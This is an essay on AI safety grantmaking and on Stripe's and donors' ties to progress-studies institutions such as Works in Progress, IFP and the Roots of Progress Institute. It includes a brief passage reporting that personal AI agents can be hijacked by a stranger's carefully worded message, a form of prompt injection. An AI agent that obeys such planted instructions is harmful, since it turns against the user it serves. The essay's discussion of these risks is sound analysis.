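The case for fast grants is strongest when the grant is small. Suppose three experts each spend a day, worth $1,000, on every application, and one applicant in ten succeeds. Review then costs $30,000 for each grant awarded, which is three times the value of a $10,000 grant but only 1.5 percent of a $2 million one.

A good shortlist makes careful review much cheaper. If the Alignment Project's experts worked on the same terms but read only the 101 full proposals, they would cost about $5,000 for each of the 60 awards, which is little compared with the size of the grants. The main drawback of a slow process is therefore the wait. Unlike a professor with a salary, a graduate who must choose between an alignment project and a job offer by the end of the month can't wait, and if she takes the job, she may never be counted among the people AI safety lost.

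Fast grants matter more for newcomers with no institution or record than for those already established in another field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, won Alignment Project grants after two stages of review, but they had established careers and universities behind them. MATS, which now trains many alignment researchers, began as a side project of some students. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), the foundation gave the program its first $250,000 in 2019, when the grant seemed highly speculative.

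Some proposals need expert reviewers. Another of the Alignment Project's grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. A clever generalist could tell within an hour that they are distinguished scientists, but not whether the method is likely to work on a large model. A funder in a hurry tends to judge the person because that is quicker, which favors applicants who are already well known or interview well. OpenAI's grants partly avoided this problem because alignment researchers ran the program, but that also made the program depend on a team that OpenAI could dissolve.

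Experts who can judge such work are scarce, and shortening the application form doesn't increase their number. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a program with $12 million to give away that considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it can't evaluate more. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners used more than 150 outside reviewers to choose 20 projects for an earlier AI safety program.

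A researcher can't hire a team on one year's money, and experiments on large models can use up $75,000 very quickly. But a quick decision can still support a long project if the funder holds back part of the money, as with Resolution's grant. Resolution will receive $108 million in any case, and another $52 million depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. A smaller funder can do much the same by quickly funding a first experiment, then deciding carefully whether to fund a second. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin as well as grants.

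A few thousand dollars from Cowen can matter to AI safety even though Coefficient Giving gives more than $1 billion a year. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its employees' time. An employee who spends two days on a $5,000 grant to a teenager could have spent them on a grant a thousand times larger, so it makes sense for the foundation to leave most teenagers to other funders. Emergent Ventures is already set up to make such small grants, but it has seldom made them for AI safety.

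## Who owns and pays for these institutions

Stripe owns Works in Progress and Stripe Press, and it earns more when companies sell and use more AI. The Roots of Progress Institute and the Institute for Progress (IFP) raise money from donors, several of whom also fund work on AI risk. No public evidence shows that an owner or donor has changed what any of these institutions published about AI, though a reader could suspect bias in either direction. Funding has affected which of them exist and how much they can do.

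### Stripe's stake in AI

Stripe says it serves the vast majority of companies building with AI. Many of them charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so each customer's bill depends on usage. Stripe bought the billing company Metronome to handle such charges. Patrick Collison expects usage-based charges to be a defining feature of the industry's next decade, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Completes Purchase of Billing Firm Metronome*.

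In August 2026 Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives businesses access to more than 400 AI models from over 80 providers. OpenRouter sends each request to a suitable model, so a company doesn't pay for an expensive one to sort its email. Stripe didn't disclose the price. Payments Dive cites a New York Times report of $7.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for the founders. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) also mentions Axios's figure of more than $8 billion. Stripe announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase (Stripe Japan, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026).

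Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls the purchase a "strategic control point" in the AI economy. Stripe can now profit both when an AI company charges its customers and when that company pays to use models. It therefore has a large stake in how much AI people use, but little in which model wins. A law that delayed new models for a year would probably cost Stripe money, while a better alignment method would not and might bring in business.

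The Collison brothers discussed this side of safety in *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, held on stage at a Stripe event in spring 2026. Gross and Friedman are AI investors who now work at Meta. Patrick Collison began by noting that Stripe had declared the previous day "day 119 of the singularity", the singularity being the period when AI starts to transform the world rapidly. Friedman said every AI laboratory's main project was to remove humans from the work of improving models. The conversation then turned to inflation and Chinese manufacturing.

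Safety came up when they discussed personal AI agents. Friedman called these "quite unsafe" because a stranger can take one over by sending it a carefully worded message, and he doesn't let his own agent read incoming email. Gross added that fear had begun to limit how fast large businesses adopt AI. Stripe has a strong reason to want that problem solved, since businesses that distrust agents buy fewer tokens. It has much less to gain from a debate about whether laboratories should automate their own research.

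### Donors to the two institutes

Jason Crawford published a list of his supporters when The Roots of Progress was still mainly a blog, the best known in the movement (Crawford, 2020). He had a grant from a progress studies tranche at Emergent Ventures. In late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, three funders that also support work on AI risk gave him money: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. His other support came from consulting for the statistics website Our World in Data and from several dozen small donors.

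The institute's later donors are harder to identify. The funding site Grantable counts $677,000 in grants to The Roots of Progress from seven grantmakers between 2021 and 2024, based on American tax filings. About three-quarters came through Vanguard Charitable, the National Philanthropic Trust and Donors Trust. These organizations manage donor-advised funds, in which a person deposits money and later recommends who should receive it. The filings list the organization but not the person, so they don't show whether any of these grants came from the head of an AI company.

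The Roots of Progress Institute also sells conference sponsorships for $5,000 to $150,000. Sponsors can put their name on a keynote or a whole track of talks. The listed benefits include branding, tickets and a room at the venue, but not a say in choosing speakers. Still, if an AI company paid $150,000 to sponsor the AI track, the organizers would know that a program awkward for the company might lose them its sponsorship the next year.

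IFP's early donors are better known. By July 2022 it had received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $480,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*. It had also received money from Emergent Ventures, FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and Patrick and John Collison. FTX collapsed that November, but IFP seems to have recovered easily, since Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, reports 2023 revenue of $8.2 million against expenses of $3.1 million. Cause IQ also lists IFP as the "Institute for Progress and Altruism", which suggests it was close to effective altruism at the start. A later supporter, the climate fund run by Giving Green, has no obvious interest in AI.

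None of the named donors to either institute is a company that builds AI models. The Collisons come closest, through Stripe.

### Coefficient Giving's two budgets

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds both AI safety and the progress movement. In March 2025 it launched a fund to spend at least $120 million over three years on speeding up economic growth and lowering the cost of living (Coefficient Giving, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund*, 2025). Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided half the money, and other private donors provided the rest. The only one of those donors named is Patrick Collison, who gave an undisclosed amount.

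The fund took over existing programs that had given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million to science and innovation since 2021. Coefficient Giving calls itself a founding donor of IFP and an early supporter of The Roots of Progress. The progress studies movement is now one of the fund's stated areas, along with housing, innovation policy and energy. AI safety is not listed because Coefficient Giving has a separate budget for it. The fund averages $40 million a year, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving committed nearly nine times that amount to AI safety.

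The two budgets also have different mixes of donors. Good Ventures provided about four-fifths of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, but only half of the abundance fund. The other half comes from donors who chose to fund growth and may not care about AI safety. Critics who hope that Coefficient Giving will make the progress movement more cautious therefore can't assume that all of the $120 million comes from donors who share that hope.

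Budget labels don't always reflect what a grant funds. Open Philanthropy once classified a $10,000 grant for an abundance conference under risks from advanced AI, although the event was about scarcity in housing, energy and infrastructure.

Money made from AI may soon fund much of this philanthropy on both sides. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new donations and is preparing organizations to receive them. If people who became rich from AI pay for most AI safety research, the safety movement will face the same suspicion that Stripe's magazine faces now.

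### The same people in several places

The Works in Progress staff page shows ties to both Mercatus and Coefficient Giving. Two Coefficient Giving announcements, *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) and *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), show further ties.

| Person | Positions and ties |
|---|---|
| Patrick Collison | Runs Stripe; advises the Roots of Progress Institute; has given to IFP and the abundance fund |
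| Tyler Cowen | Runs Emergent Ventures at Mercatus; advises the Roots of Progress Institute |
| Sam Bowman | Editor in chief of Works in Progress; on the Mercatus board |
| Ben Southwood | Executive editor of Works in Progress; part of three Emergent Ventures grants |
| Saloni Dattani | Founding editor of Works in Progress; advises Coefficient Giving |
| Matt Clancy | Leads the abundance fund; was also a senior fellow at IFP when he got the job |
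| Caleb Watney | Co-founded IFP; former Mercatus research fellow; oversees the abundance fund and American AI policy at Coefficient Giving |

The institutions work together too. IFP and Works in Progress are among the co-hosts that Roots of Progress Institute lists for its 2026 conference.

A small movement will always have some overlapping roles, and most are harmless. Bowman's seat on the Mercatus board doesn't give him a vote on Cowen's grants. Clancy's case is a clearer conflict of interest, because he took charge of a fund for progress institutions while holding a post at one his employer had helped found. Watney now supervises both Clancy's fund and grants on AI policy. If IFP applied for money from either, people would reasonably want to know who else had reviewed the application.

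Watney's job matters most for AI. He could steer AI safety funding toward projects that also speed up innovation, or persuade progress institutes to take safety more seriously. He has said he wants people "in the room to debate the tradeoffs", which fits either. His grants over the next few years will be better evidence of his direction than his career so far.

### How an owner could tilt a magazine

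Stripe could influence coverage of AI without Collison editing any drafts, because editors know who pays them. A halt to AI development would hurt the business of many of Stripe's customers, so an editor might turn down an article calling for one without mentioning Stripe, or even noticing the reason. This kind of influence leaves no trace, so the lack of a scandal doesn't rule it out.

An owner can also influence a magazine by choosing which one to buy. Works in Progress was already part of the movement Collison had called for, and he would probably not have bought a magazine devoted to slowing technology down. Stripe's money let three of the editors work on it full-time and publish more, which is a documented effect on what people read but not on what the editors think.

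Collison's beliefs would explain most of the same facts, which is the main difficulty with the suspicion. He co-wrote the Atlantic essay in 2019, long before AI was a large part of Stripe's business. A man who thinks technology usually improves the world is likely both to pay for optimistic magazines and to sell services to AI companies. The magazine would then be optimistic, and the company would profit from AI, even if neither affected the other.

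When it joined Stripe, Works in Progress said that it had editorial independence but would generally avoid subjects in which Stripe might have a direct interest, such as global payments infrastructure. It didn't mention any contract or outside body that would protect its independence if Stripe changed its mind. But the promise is public, and breaking it would embarrass Stripe.

The second part of that promise has become awkward. In 2022 it covered payments, but now that Stripe owns OpenRouter, it could cover almost everything about the price, choice and use of AI models. The rule is meant to prevent bias, but if the editors applied it strictly, they would turn down articles that warn about AI, including those on AI safety, as well as articles that praise it, and the magazine would look much as it does now.

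There is no evidence that the editors read the rule this way. They published Deena Mousa's article on radiologists in 2025, when Stripe already had many AI customers. Their preference for underrated subjects also explains why they publish so little on AI. They could settle the question by saying whether the rule applies to AI.

### What happened after the takeover

Stripe took over the magazine in 2022, and the magazine published Séb Krier's introduction to AI safety that December. The editors may have commissioned the article earlier, but they published it under the new owner, which suggests that Stripe was not trying to keep AI risk out of the magazine.

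It is hard to judge from the years since the takeover whether the owner has interfered. Both of the magazine's known AI articles appeared after the takeover, so there is no earlier coverage to compare them with. ChatGPT also came out within months of the change of owner, which would make it hard to tell the effects of the two apart. If a fully independent Works in Progress published a safety article every two years on average, it would still have about a 40 percent chance of publishing one or none in four years, so the single article that did appear is no sign of interference.

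An owner in Stripe's position would presumably like articles on how AI is making businesses more productive, but the magazine has published hardly any. Mousa's article explains why hospitals get less out of AI than its makers hoped, which doesn't help sell AI. This record is evidence against the idea that Stripe uses the magazine to promote AI, but not against the idea that the magazine quietly avoids the subject.

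Stripe Press is part of Stripe, so the question is what Stripe chooses to publish rather than whether it interferes. *The Scaling Era* suits Stripe's interests in some ways, because it treats AI as the most important technology of the age and gives ample space to the people who build it. But it also gives space to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposed moratorium would be terrible for Stripe's business. A cut to the book's advertising removed the question about misaligned AI. Critics should look for changes like this, but the cut could have been made only to shorten the text.

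### Whether safety donors pull the other way

IFP gives safety more attention than the magazine or the grant program does, and safety-minded donors paid for much of its early work. The donors may have influenced IFP's views, or they may have chosen IFP because it already agreed with them, since its founders had already named effective altruism as a movement they admired. Whether or not the donors influenced its views, their money probably affected how large the institute became, because Watney says Coefficient Giving bet on IFP when it was "just getting off the ground".

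The Roots of Progress received early money from the same kinds of donor but gave little attention to their main worry. Five years after those grants, the institute's fellowship still focused more on smaller dangers. It turned toward AI safety only in 2026, when AI's growing abilities gave Crawford a reason unrelated to donors.

Works in Progress is the clearest case of an AI safety funder not steering a magazine toward the subject at all. Besides Dattani's role as an adviser, two of the foundation's employees, Mousa and Clancy, have written for the magazine. Clancy's article was about the value of technological progress, according to a newsletter from Coefficient Giving. Either could have proposed an article on AI safety. Perhaps they did and the editors refused, but it seems more likely that they wrote about what they knew.

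### What would show influence

The best evidence of a donor's influence would be a document or a witness, such as an email from Stripe about a draft, a contract that lets a donor approve publications, or a former editor who describes an article that Stripe stopped. Some donors state their conditions openly, as with the archaeology grants at Emergent Ventures, so nobody has to guess whether the money made a difference.

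Without documents, an outsider could ask writers what happened to their pitches. Suppose Works in Progress accepted one in ten pitches about the benefits of AI and none of 40 about its dangers. If each pitch about dangers also had a one-in-ten chance, all 40 would be rejected only about 1.5 percent of the time. But this would show only that the editors prefer one kind of article, or that people who write about danger send worse pitches. To connect the preference to Stripe, the outsider would need to compare the magazine with a similar one that has no owner in the AI business, or show that the preference changed after Stripe's interests did.

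The OpenRouter purchase is such a change, because Stripe can now benefit from articles about which models businesses should use, or about Chinese models with freely available weights. Before November 2026, it gained little from any particular article on these subjects. A reader could list what Works in Progress and Stripe Press publish on them over the next three years, then check whether they disclose who owns OpenRouter and whether they treat these subjects more favorably than AI dangers that don't affect Stripe's sales.
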